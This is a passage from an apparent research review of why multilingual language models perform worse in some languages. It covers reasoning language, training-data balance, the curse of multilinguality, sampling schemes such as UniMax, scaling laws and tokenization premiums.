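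This is weak evidence against Kang and colleagues, because a number counts as read if it appears anywhere in the response. A model could repeat 30, 12 and 6 without understanding that the baker sold the 12 rolls, and its mistake would show up only in the results. Some of the growth is also expected, since a model usually needs every step to be right to answer correctly. The final stage also includes failures to follow instructions. Models put their answer in the required box 94.5% of the time in German but only 77.1% in Marathi.

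*MGSM-Pro* sorts the mistakes of DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash into misunderstandings of the language, faulty logic and faulty arithmetic. DeepSeek V3's rate of language errors was below 10% in every language with plenty of text, but 62% in Twi, which is spoken in Ghana. Language errors often led to faulty logic later in the solution, while the rate of arithmetic errors was about the same in all languages.

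### The language of the reasoning

The two studies also tested different behavior. Kang and colleagues looked only at models that reason in English. Enevoldsen and colleagues ran 33 of their 46 tests with reasoning off and gave the instructions in the language of the problem, so a model given a Marathi problem had to understand Marathi and probably also wrote much of its working in Marathi.

In *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages*, Barua, Eisape and colleagues (2025) measured these two demands separately. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 English examples of long reasoning and tested it on competition mathematics problems, machine-translated into nine languages. The model reasoned either in English or in the language of the question. It scored 94.6% on English questions. In the table, the understanding loss is the drop from that score when only the question changes language,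 and the reasoning loss is the further drop when the reasoning changes language too.

| Language | Reasoning in English (%) | Reasoning in the question's language (%) | Understanding loss | Reasoning loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 94.4 | 89.2 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Thai | 91.6 | 77.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |
| Telugu | 90.2 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 60.2 |
| Swahili | 71.4 | 21.2 | 23.2 | 50.2 |

The model understood Telugu questions nearly as well as English ones but could rarely solve them when it had to reason in Telugu. In Swahili it had trouble with both understanding and reasoning. Barua and colleagues tested distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and found that larger models mostly closed the understanding gap, except in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. Reasoning in the question's language stayed far behind English at every size.

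*Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It examines the reasoning of Qwen3 models in 12 languages and finds that reasoning in low-resource languages often leaves out key facts or puts steps in the wrong order. These failures occur even when the question is in English, so misreading the question can't explain them.

Kang and colleagues are therefore probably right about models that reason in English, at least for languages with little text. Their result does not carry over to models that have to reason in the user's language. The size of the reasoning loss also depends on training, and Qwen3-8B had learned long reasoning only from English examples. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) trained models to reason in five languages other than English. Switching only the questions to English raised these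 models' average accuracy by 1.3 to 5.5 points, so understanding the question still matters after such training.

### Wrong answers and unsure answers

Mathematics problems contain all the information a model needs, but a model can fail a factual question because it learned the fact in one language and cannot recall it in another. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models in this situation favour a different answer or become less confident in the right one.

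One of their questions, taken from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi, is when Kreeda Bharti was established (1992). Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly in Hindi but often got the year wrong in Hebrew. Its guesses in other languages were spread around 1992, which would be unlikely if the model could access the fact only in Hindi.

To test this more widely, Piratla and colleagues asked five models each question ten times in every language and combined the answers. Combining should bring a model's answers in different languages closer together if they differ because the model is uncertain, since random errors cancel out, but not if the model has learned different answers in each language. The answers did move closer together. The researchers estimate that about 90% of questions on the Wikipedia test, and 95% on a multiple-choice test that mixes languages within a question, fit the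 pattern of an uncertain model. Methods based on combining answers raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

The estimate for the Wikipedia test is indirect, since it depends on how close the average vectors of the answers are, and different answers can have similar vectors. The experiment also doesn't show why a model is unsure. The model may recall the fact only weakly when the question is in Hebrew, or it may be unsure what the question means. Still, the results fit poorly with the idea that a model can use a fact only in the language in which it read it. Artetxe and colleagues suspected something similar of XLM-R, but Piratla and colleagues tested much larger and newer models, which may share more knowledge between languages.

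## Training data, model capacity and the balance between languages

Enevoldsen and colleagues' regression linked scores to the amount of web text in a language but could not isolate the effect of the text itself. To do that, researchers have to pretrain models and vary the amount of text, the number of languages, the size of the network or each language's share of the training. Most of these experiments use small models because each run requires pretraining a model from scratch.

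### How much text a language needs

A model learns how a word is used from the contexts in which it appears. The web text used to train XLM-R contains 55.6 billion tokens of English and 8 million of Oromo. A word that occurs once per million tokens therefore appears about 55,600 times in the English text and eight times in the Oromo, which gives the model very few Oromo examples to learn from.

Conneau and colleagues estimated that an encoder like BERT usually needs at least a few hundred mebibytes of text. They pretrained single-language encoders, first on Wikipedia and then on web pages, and tested them on XNLI.

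| Language | Pretrained on Wikipedia (%) | Pretrained on web pages (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English | 84.5 | 86.7 |
| French | 78.6 | 81.2 |
| Swahili | 60.1 | 70.8 |
| Urdu | 57.3 | 65.1 |

In Swahili and Urdu, pretraining on Wikipedia worked about as well as no pretraining at all, so nearly all of the accuracy in those languages came from fine-tuning. Pretraining on web pages, which provided far more text, cut the accuracy gap between English and Swahili from 24.4 points to 15.9. Each encoder learned only one language, so competition between languages can't explain the low Swahili score. Web pages also differ from Wikipedia in subject and style, which may account for some of the improvement.

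*The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026), a research review, concludes that performance gaps rarely arise because some languages are inherently harder to model. Gaps often shrink when researchers equalize how much content a model gets from each language and how finely the tokenizer splits the text.

Text in other languages can make up for some of the shortage of training text in one language. When Conneau and colleagues pretrained one encoder on the Wikipedias of seven languages, it scored 62.3% in Urdu, 5 points more than the encoder pretrained only on Urdu. In Swahili the gain was less than a point.

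### The curse of multilinguality

Conneau and colleagues found that adding languages to pretraining eventually lowers accuracy, an effect they called the curse of multilinguality. They pretrained the same network on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages. Going from 7 languages to 15 raised XNLI accuracy, especially in Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language, and the average went from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100.

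Conneau and colleagues argue that their 30-language model performed worse than their 7-language one because languages compete for a fixed number of parameters. An adjustment that improves predictions in Finnish may worsen them in Thai, and each added language leaves less of the network for the others. Widening the network from 768 to 960 numbers per vector brought the 30-language model back level with the 7-language one. Widening it to 1,152 was not enough for 100 languages, which they attribute to not having enlarged the shared vocabulary.

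Vocabulary cannot be the whole explanation. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studied models that read text as images and so have no vocabulary for languages to share. When the researchers added languages, scores in the original languages fell on all five benchmarks, even though the data and computation per language stayed fixed. A larger model more than made up the loss.

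A second 2026 study, *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization*, supports the same conclusion on a narrower task, rewriting informal spelling in its standard form. With 12 languages, performance dropped by about 40% when the total amount of text grew with each added language, and by about 52% when the total stayed fixed. The best number of languages averaged two or three. The experiment could not separate the effect of too few parameters from that of interference between the languages' representations.

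It is also unclear which part of the network runs out of capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the embedding vectors need not be the limit. The number of extra dimensions required grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and 30 more could be enough for 7,000 languages. But the proof shows only that a good arrangement of the vectors exists, and training may not find it. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026) suggests attention as another possible bottleneck. Attention heads relate the words of a sentence to each other, and a model has too few of them to give every language its own.

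### Sampling small languages more often

If developers sampled text in proportion to what is available, a model would hardly ever read the smallest languages. They usually correct for this with a formula. If p_i is language i's share of the available text, its share of the training is:

q_i = p_i^a / Σ_j p_j^a

Setting a = 1 leaves each language's share unchanged, and a = 0 gives every language the same share. XLM-R used a = 0.3 and mBERT used 0.7. Some papers give the temperature τ = 1/a instead, so a temperature of 3.33 is the same setting as a = 0.3.

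Suppose three languages make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the text. With a = 0.3, the powers add up to 1.706, and dividing each by that sum gives the new shares:

| Share of the text (p) | p^0.3 | Share of the training (q) | q / p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.969 | 57% | 0.6 |
| 9% | 0.486 | 28% | 3.2 |
| 1% | 0.251 | 15% | 14.7 |

Training samples the smallest language about 15 times as often as it would in proportion to its share of the data. Conneau and colleagues found that higher values of the sampling exponent a helped English and French, lower values helped Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 worked best overall.

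Extra training on a small language repeats the same text. If the three languages total 100 billion tokens and the model trains on 100 billion tokens, it reads the smallest language's 1 billion tokens almost 15 times and leaves more than a third of the largest language's text unread. Real collections are more uneven. *UniMax* (Chung, Constant and colleagues, 2023) used mC4, a collection of web text with 92,000 times as much English as Yoruba. With a = 0.3 and a trillion tokens of training, a model would read the text in the smallest languages more than 100 times.

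Each repetition teaches the model less. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, describe this with a formula for the effective amount of text, where U is the number of different tokens and D, which is larger than U, is the number the model reads:

effective tokens = U · [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly the value of repeating a text fades. If λ were 0.5, for example, training on a text 4 times would be equivalent to training once on 2.6 times as much fresh text, and training on it 15 times would be equivalent to training once on only 3.0 times as much.

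Extra repetition can harm a model, although in this formula it is useless at worst. Chung and colleagues measured how well models predicted Yoruba text held out of training. With a = 0.3, their largest model, which has about 13 billion parameters, eventually got worse at this as it memorized the Yoruba it had already seen. The problem was weak in a medium-sized model and appeared in the smallest only after longer training, so earlier experiments with small models and short training runs could easily have missed it. Heavy repetition also makes a model more likely to memorize private information.

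### Capping the repetition

Chung and colleagues proposed UniMax, which spreads the training budget across languages as evenly as possible without making more than N passes through any language's text. It allocates the budget from the language with the least text to the one with the most. Each language gets an equal share of the remaining budget, capped at N passes through its text.

For the same three languages, with 90, 9 and 1 billion tokens, a budget of 100 billion and N = 4, an equal share would be about 33 billion tokens. The smallest language can supply at most 4 billion, which leaves 96 billion for the other two, or 48 billion each. The middle language can supply at most 36 billion, so the largest gets the remaining 60 billion. The shares are 60%, 36% and 4%. With a budget of 12 billion tokens or less, all three languages would get the same amount.

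On TyDi QA, a test whose questions native speakers wrote in their own languages, UniMax beat both proportional sampling and a = 0.3 at all three model sizes. In a longer run with the smallest model, UniMax scored 83.1, against 82.8 for a = 0.3 and 81.2 for proportional sampling. Most of the gain over proportional sampling came from giving small languages more weight, and the cap added little. Chung and colleagues fine-tuned on examples in every test language, so these results reflect how well the models represent each language rather than how well a task transfers from English.

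English made up 47.7% of the training under proportional sampling and about 1% under UniMax, yet the English score was only about 1% higher with proportional sampling. Chung and colleagues think that the text in other languages also improved the model's English.

### What a second language is worth

Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, measured the benefit of adding text from other languages for 252 languages by pretraining more than 10,000 small models. For each language, they trained some models on that language alone and others on that language plus ten more. They kept the tokenizer and the amount of text in the original language the same. They then worked out how much text in that language a single-language model would need to do as well as the multilingual one.

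For a language with 1 million tokens of text, the best result came from adding 100 million tokens from ten similar languages, which was equivalent to having 33% more text in the language itself. Text from other languages was therefore an inefficient substitute, with about 300 tokens needed to match one extra token in the language itself. Adding ten dissimilar languages instead was equivalent to having 22% more text. Similarity in grammar explained 24.2% of the variation in the results, and including geographic distance and shared vocabulary raised that only to 26.4%.

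Languages with a billion tokens of their own text always performed worse when other languages were added to the training data. Adding a billion tokens of other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the language's own text, or 88% in the smallest models. Larger models were harmed less, which suggests that limited capacity was the cause. But these larger models had only 45 million parameters, less than a tenth of XLM-R, so the exact percentages are unlikely to hold for current models.

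Longpre and colleagues went up to 8 billion parameters in 774 training runs. They measured loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of training:

L = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, and the other letters are constants estimated from the runs. If φ is positive, each added language uses up capacity. If ψ is negative, transfer between languages reduces the amount of text needed in each. The estimates were φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, which Longpre and colleagues call a mild curse, partly offset by transfer.

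A developer can use the law to estimate what is needed to add languages without worsening performance on any of the existing ones. The paper gives the figures for four times as many languages, and the other rows below follow from the same exponents.

| Languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| × 2 | × 1.18 | × 1.66 | × 0.83 |
| × 4 | × 1.40 | × 2.74 | × 0.68 |
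| × 10 | × 1.75 | × 5.33 | × 0.53 |

Computation grows almost in proportion to the number of languages, since four times as many languages require 1.40 × 2.74 = 3.8 times as much computation. This assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training and that no text repeats. Neither assumption is realistic for a language like Yoruba, so the law predicts the computation needed to add Italian or Korean better than it does for most of the world's languages.

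The same study measured which languages help which. The researchers recorded the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model after 42 billion tokens of one language, then trained a second model on an equal mix of that language and another and counted the tokens it needed to reach the same loss. A pair scored 0 if the second model needed 84 billion tokens, because it had still used 42 billion in the first language and the other language had contributed nothing. A pair would score 0.5 at 63 billion tokens and −0.5 at 105 billion. The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training data.

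Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts −0.39, so most languages hindered each other, though related pairs such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language was. However, Chung and colleagues cite a study of 22 languages in which English was one of only four that made the others worse on average. One language often helps another without being helped in return, and across all pairs there was no significant correlation between how much A helps B and how much B helps A.

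Longpre and colleagues compared two ways of building a model for one language, training from scratch and continuing to train a multilingual model. Continuing was better with fewer than about 144 billion tokens of training, and starting from scratch was better above 283 billion. In between, the better choice depended on the language.

### Too many languages, or too much bad text?

In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) dispute that the number of languages is the problem. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, keeping English at 40% of the tokens and dividing the rest among 25 to 400 other languages. The table shows the loss in English.

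| Other languages | Sampled in proportion to their text | Sampled with τ = 3.3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 |

With proportional sampling, adding 375 languages did not raise the loss in English or in the other languages. With τ = 3.3, which favors small languages, the loss in the other languages rose by up to about 0.1. Foroutan and colleagues attribute this to text quality, because the smallest languages have the noisiest web data and favoring them means training on more of it.

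These results conflict less with the earlier ones than they seem to. The researchers added languages in order of size, so under proportional sampling the last few hundred made up very little of the training data and needed little of the model's capacity. When the small languages got a substantial share, performance in the other languages fell, as Conneau and colleagues would have predicted. Either noise or limited capacity could explain this drop, and telling them apart would require clean text in hundreds of languages, which does not exist.

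In the study, when the training total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, raising the share of English to about 40% barely affected performance in the other languages, but raising it further made performance worse. When the other languages had a fixed 90 billion tokens and English was added on top, English could make up 60% of the training data without harming them. Performance in the other languages depends on how much text the model gets in them, so a large percentage of English is harmful only if it displaces that text. Introducing the languages in stages, starting with English, made no difference to final performance in the others.

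Much of the training text is bad. Chung and colleagues report that only 40% of the documents labelled as Marathi in mC4 were well-formed Marathi. Half were in other languages, and the rest were not language. When they made the language filter stricter, it removed 86% of the Welsh text.

*ÜberWeb* (2026) tests how much curating training data improves model performance across languages. It comes from DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation. The company filtered documents, selected a varied set and had a language model rephrase some of them. It then trained models with 3 billion parameters on equal parts English and one other language, repeating this for 13 languages. Curating only the English text raised scores in the other language by an average of 3.9%, while curating both raised them by 16.9%. These gains are relative, so a score of 40% would rise to about 42% with curated English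 and 47% with both curated. Curating the English text helped more in languages closer to English.

DatologyAI concludes that the curse of multilinguality comes from correctable faults in the data, but its experiment can't show this because every model learned exactly two languages, so the number of languages never varied. The experiment does show that English filtering methods are a poor substitute for curating each language separately. It may understate the gains from curation, because the "uncurated" text came from public collections that other teams had already filtered heavily.

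In a larger run, DatologyAI trained models on a trillion tokens, with 7.75% in the 13 other languages, or about 6 billion tokens per language. It reports that the models matched other open models that used 4 to 10 times as much computation. A small share of the training data can therefore be enough, at least for languages with billions of good tokens to choose from. Bengali, Hindi and Arabic were the scarcest languages in the study, and all three have far more text than Yoruba.

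### English models that work in other languages

Models can pick up other languages from much smaller amounts of text, even when their developers meant to train them only on English. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, ran a language-detection program over six standard collections of English text. Less than 1% of the text was in other languages, but in the largest collections that still came to hundreds of millions of tokens. They checked 200 flagged lines from each collection and confirmed that most were non-English. A few contained a phrase next to its English translation.

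Blevins and Zettlemoyer then tested English encoders on labelling parts of speech in more than 50 languages. After fine-tuning in each language, the English model RoBERTa was on average only 2.65 points behind the multilingual XLM-R. When only a small classifier on top of the network was trained, it was 12.5 points behind. RoBERTa did better in languages that its English training data accidentally contained more of, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.67, while similarity to English mattered less.

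The correlations were weaker for BERT and T5, two other English models whose vocabularies replace many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. Foreign text that has mostly been replaced this way can't teach a model much. Nobody retrained RoBERTa on purely English text to confirm the cause, and Blevins and Zettlemoyer doubt that anyone could, because language detectors are too unreliable to clean a collection of that size. Labelling parts of speech is also an easy task, and a model that can do it in Basque may still be unable to answer a question in Basque.

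### Machine-translated training text

When a language has too little good text, developers can translate text into it from another language. In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated about 100 billion tokens of educational English web pages, sentence by sentence, into nine languages, including Swahili and Welsh. They used a small translation model to test whether rough translations would be good enough. Translating everything into one language took about a week on a single processor. They then trained TransWebLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on equal amounts of text in English and the nine other languages, so about 90% of its training data was non-English.

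The table compares TransWebLLM with other small open models. Each score is an average over several tests, with five solved examples in the prompt. The tests differ between languages, so scores are comparable down a column but not across a row.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | English (%) | French (%) | Arabic (%) | Swahili (%) | Welsh (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 2.6 | 62.4 | 49.8 | 37.3 | 40.2 | 32.3 |
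| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 | 62.9 | 48.7 | 37.4 | 38.0 | 31.8 |
| EuroLLM | 1.7 | 58.0 | 47.9 | 38.9 | – | – |
| CroissantLLM | 1.3 | 53.3 | 45.7 | – | – | – |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 | 57.2 | 44.1 | 32.9 | 36.7 | 31.5 |
| TransWebLLM | 1.3 | 56.3 | 46.1 | 39.3 | 44.4 | 38.7 |

TransWebLLM did best in Swahili and Welsh, where it beat Gemma by 4 and 6 points. In Welsh, Gemma and Qwen2.5 scored less than a point above TinyLlama, a mainly English model, so they had probably learned almost no Welsh. Averaged over the nine non-English languages, TransWebLLM and Gemma tied at 43.8%. Gemma scored 6 points higher in English, so TransWebLLM's even mix of languages narrowed the gap between English and the other languages by 6 points, entirely through a lower English score. However, TransWebLLM is half Gemma's size and was trained on far less text.

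Most of the non-English tests are translations from English, which may favor models trained on translated text. Web pages translated from English also lack information found only in Welsh or Swahili sources. The choice of documents to translate matters too. When DatologyAI added translations of random English documents to its Hindi, Bengali and Arabic data, scores hardly changed, while translations of documents selected for quality raised them by about 5%. Full curation of the text in each language did better than either.

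Training on mostly ordinary text with a large non-English share produced mixed results for EuroLLM and CroissantLLM. EuroLLM, whose training data was about half English, has a smaller network than Gemma. It scored higher than Gemma in Arabic and Italian but lower in French, German, Russian and Spanish. CroissantLLM was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens of French, ten times as many as TransWebLLM, but scored slightly lower in French. It scored less than 2 points higher than TinyLlama, whose developers had not set out to teach it French.

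## Tokenization, scripts and language structure

Developers measure training text in tokens, but a token of Amharic usually holds much less content than a token of English. The tokenizer splits text before the model processes it, so it could cause part of the language gap even in languages with plenty of training text. A tokenizer built for one language clearly improved mBERT's results in most tests. It is less certain how much tokenization reduces the accuracy of current chat models.

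### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers build their vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. As *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) describes it, the procedure starts with single letters, finds the two pieces that most often appear next to each other, and adds the joined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary is full.

Suppose the text consists of "the" seven times, "this" four times, "is" twice and the Swedish word "det" ("it") twice. The first four steps are:

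| Step | Most frequent pair | Count | New entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | t + h | 11 | th |
| 2 | th + e | 7 | the |
| 3 | i + s | 6 | is |
| 4 | th + is | 4 | this |

If the vocabulary is now full, every English word is a single token and the Swedish "det" is still three. Mostly Swedish text would have given the opposite result, because the procedure has no built-in preference for English.

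The vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 has about 200,000 entries. It includes "meeting" but not the Swedish "mötet", which is split into "mö" and "tet". This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap, because "mötet" means "the meeting", which also takes at least two tokens in English. Whole sentences are a better test. Silfverström, a co-founder of the company Klang, ran the same 3,000 sentences in five languages through 12 recent models. Swedish took 32% to 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish took up to twice as many as English.

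### Fertility and the tokenization premium

Fertility is the average number of tokens per word. A fertility of 1 means that the vocabulary contains every word in the text. mBERT's vocabulary has 119,547 entries for 104 languages, or about 1,150 per language if divided evenly. *How Good is Your Tokenizer?* (Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2020) compared mBERT's fertility with that of tokenizers built for a single language. mBERT's fertility was close to theirs in English, Indonesian, Japanese and Chinese, but much higher in Arabic, Finnish, Korean, Russian and Turkish.

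Fertility is awkward for comparing languages because a word can express more in one language than in another. The Finnish word "talossani" means "in my house", so a tokenizer could cut it into three pieces and still use no more tokens than in English. The tokenization premium avoids this problem by dividing the number of tokens a text takes in one language by the number its translation takes in English. With OpenAI's tokenizer for GPT-4, the premium was about 1.6 for Italian, 2.6 for Bulgarian and 3 for Arabic.

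*Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) measured tokenization premiums for 31 languages on articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, using seven tokenizers released in 2023 and 2024. Amharic had a premium of 10 in older tokenizers and 6.8 in the newest commercial one. Indigenous South American languages had premiums between 1.6 and 2.7. Camara corrected for tokenizers that replace text they can't encode with a placeholder, because they would otherwise appear efficient.

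### Bytes and scripts

Computers store text as bytes, usually in an encoding called UTF-8. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three. The total also depends on how many characters a language needs, as the words for "cat" illustrate:

| Language | Word | Characters | Bytes per character | Total bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | cat | 3 | 1 | 3 |
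| Chinese | 猫 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Arabic | قط | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Amharic | ድመት | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Hindi | बिल्ली | 6 | 3 | 18 |

A Hindi reader sees two written units in the last word, but the computer stores its consonants, vowel signs and joining mark as separate characters. The byte premium is the number of bytes a text takes relative to its translation in a reference language, here English. One word is not enough to estimate a language's premium, but the table shows why using three bytes per character puts Chinese at little disadvantage.

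Byte length affects tokenization because byte-pair encoding now often starts from bytes instead of letters. An English letter is then in the vocabulary from the beginning, whereas an Amharic character needs two merges to become one token. If the tokenizer's training text contains too little Amharic for those merges, a single character takes two or three tokens.

Some of these tokens contain only part of a character. Shani and colleagues point out that the model can then treat unrelated characters as partly alike because they share bytes. Starting from whole characters would prevent this, but the vocabulary would need about 130,000 entries before the first merge just to cover Unicode, the standard for the world's scripts.

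### How fragmentation could lower accuracy

A high premium reduces how much a model learns from a fixed number of training tokens. If a developer sets aside a billion tokens for a language with a premium of 2, those tokens hold only as much content as 500 million tokens of English. This should matter most for languages such as Hindi, which have more text than developers choose to use. For the smallest languages, developers often use all the text they have, so a high premium does not reduce the amount of content in the training data.

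Tokenization can also hide how words are built. The Turkish word "evlerimde" ("in my houses") starts with "ev" ("house"). A tokenizer based only on frequency might split it into "evl", "erim" and "de", and the model then couldn't directly apply what it had learned about "ev". Byte-pair encoding often splits words this way because it doesn't take stems and endings into account.

Finally, a model can handle only a limited number of tokens at once, its context window. At a premium of 6.8, a window of 100,000 tokens holds as much content in Amharic as about 14,700 tokens hold in English. This makes it harder to summarize a long report, but it cannot explain a gap on short exam questions, which fit easily in either language.

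Longer sequences also require more computation. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues write in *The Token Tax* that doubling the number of tokens quadruples the cost and time of training. The computation for attention does quadruple if the sequences double in length, because attention relates every token to every other. The computation in the rest of the network only doubles, so a fourfold increase is an upper limit.

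### What happened when researchers changed the tokenizer

Rust and colleagues first compared mBERT with existing single-language models in nine languages, fine-tuning each on labelled examples in the test language. The largest differences were in dependency parsing, where the model must identify which word each word depends on and how the two are related. The table gives the percentage of words for which each model got both right.

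| Language | Single-language model (%) | mBERT (%) | Difference (points) | mBERT's fertility much higher? | Single-language model saw much more text? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish | 73.2 | 67.4 | 5.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Finnish | 94.4 | 88.7 | 5.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Arabic | 85.6 | 83.8 | 1.8 | Yes | Yes |
| Korean | 87.2 | 85.7 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Russian | 89.9 | 88.5 | 1.4 | Yes | No |
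| Japanese | 93.0 | 92.3 | 0.7 | No | No |
| English | 89.7 | 89.1 | 0.6 | No | No |
| Chinese | 85.6 | 85.0 | 0.6 | No | No |
| Indonesian | 78.1 | 79.3 | −1.2 | No | Yes |

mBERT lost most in the five languages whose words it splits too finely. In four of those five, however, the single-language model had also read far more text, more than 40 times as much in Turkish. Only Russian and Indonesian separate the two explanations. The Russian model won with a similar amount of text, and the Indonesian one lost despite having more. That points to the tokenizer, but two languages on one task are thin evidence, and the models also came from different teams.

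Rust and colleagues trained new single-language models on the same text, once with mBERT's tokenizer and once with a specialized one. They also replaced mBERT's tokenizer with a specialized one. The specialized tokenizer did better in 38 of 48 comparisons across both kinds of model, and in 20 of 24 for mBERT. They concluded that the tokenizer matters about as much as the amount of pretraining text.

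These experiments are the best evidence that tokenization causes part of the gap, because they changed the tokenizer and kept the text the same. They used labelled data in every test language, so they measure how well a model handles a language, not how well a task transfers from English. They also date from 2020, and a model with billions of parameters may recombine split words more easily.

### Are some languages harder to model?

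Some languages might still be harder to model even if tokenizers and training text were equally good in every language. Researchers have mainly suspected languages with many word forms, because a model sees fewer examples of each form when a verb or noun has dozens of them. Shani and colleagues describe early research that supported this view. In a 2018 study of 21 languages by Cotterell and colleagues, models were worse at predicting text in languages with richer word forms, and the effect largely disappeared when the researchers replaced each word with its dictionary form. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the replacement also removes endings that the model would have had to predict.

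Later studies attributed more of the gap to how developers tokenize text and measure its quantity. Tokenizers that split words between stems and endings reduced the differences. Shani and colleagues also cite *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (2025) by Arnett and Bergen, which found that differences linked to word forms and vocabulary became much weaker once the amounts of training text were equalized by byte premium. A language with a byte premium of 2 needs about twice as many bytes as English to express the same content, so it is given twice as many bytes of training text. Earlier comparisons that matched raw bytes had in effect given such languages half as much content as English.

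The choice of measure can also create or hide differences between languages. Researchers often test a model by how many bits it needs to predict a text, with fewer bits meaning better prediction. Suppose a model needs 60 bits for an English sentence and 60 for its translation, but the tokenizer cuts the English into 10 tokens and the translation into 30. The score is then 6 bits per token in English and 2 in the other language, which makes the other language look three times as easy. Dividing by bytes has a similar flaw when one script uses more bytes for the same content. Comparing the total bits for each sentence is fairer.

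Word order helps predict how well a model transfers from one language to another, but it does not reliably predict how hard a language is to model on its own. Japanese puts the verb at the end of the sentence, which may be no harder to learn than the English order, but a model trained mostly on English has more to adjust. A model trained mainly on Japanese might have similar trouble with English.

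The evidence on word forms supports fairly well Shani and colleagues' view that few gaps come from the languages themselves. But much of this evidence concerns text prediction, and they note that a model can predict text well and still do poorly on tasks, so their view may not hold for answering questions or solving problems.

### Does high fertility lower accuracy in newer models?

Two studies of generative models seem to disagree about whether fertility is linked to accuracy. Lundin and colleagues tested ten models on AfriMMLU, a knowledge test, in five subjects and 16 African languages. Higher fertility was associated with lower accuracy for every model and in every subject. In a regression on school mathematics problems, Enevoldsen and colleagues found no meaningful effect of relative fertility, which had a coefficient of −0.04 (p = 0.19), compared with −0.25 for grammatical distance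 from English.

The AfriMMLU result is a correlation that we would expect even if fragmentation did no harm. A language with little text gets few vocabulary entries, which raises its fertility, and few training examples, which lowers the model's accuracy.

In the mathematics study, fertility and grammatical distance from English had a correlation of 0.8 across languages, too high to estimate their effects separately. Enevoldsen and colleagues therefore used relative fertility, which is a model's fertility in a language minus the average for all the models. For example, if three models split Marathi words into 4, 5 and 6 tokens on average, their relative fertilities are −1, 0 and 1. The researchers used a regression to test whether the third model does worse in Marathi than its size and other properties would predict.

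The regression cannot show whether the average of 5 tokens is itself harmful. If every tokenizer cuts Marathi too finely, any resulting loss is attributed to grammatical distance, because distance and average fertility rise together. Enevoldsen and colleagues acknowledge that their distance coefficient includes both. Part of the −0.25 could therefore come from tokenization, but the regression cannot show how much.

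The comparison between tokenizers is also narrow. Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer, so the 35 models use only about nine, and none of the 15 languages is as badly fragmented as Amharic. The study is good evidence that a somewhat better tokenizer makes little difference on simple mathematics. It is much weaker evidence about languages in which a single character can take three tokens, and it does not contradict what Rust and colleagues found with mBERT.

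### Changing the vocabulary

Arnett et al. (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, found that simply enlarging the vocabulary does not reduce premiums. A likely reason is that a larger vocabulary also shortens English text, and the premium is measured relative to English. Developers have already tried larger vocabularies, with 32,000 entries in Llama 2 and 256,000 in Gemma 2. The difference between the best and worst tokenizers narrowed over that period, but the text used to build vocabularies also became more multilingual.

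Two other changes did reduce premiums: choosing a different vocabulary size for each language, and letting the tokenizer merge pieces across spaces, so that a frequent phrase such as "of the" can become one token. The second change also reduced the number of tokens overall. Both results concern token counts, and smaller premiums do not necessarily make a model more accurate.

Premiums also depend on the text used to build the vocabulary. Camara tested a vocabulary built from Portuguese on 13 languages of the Global South that use the Latin alphabet, and it gave lower premiums than any of the global tokenizers for 11 of them. The reduction was about 24% for Guarani and Quechua, which would turn a premium of 2 into about 1.5. Neither language is related to Portuguese, but both have borrowed words from Spanish, which may help. A vocabulary like this would not help Amharic, which has its own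 script.

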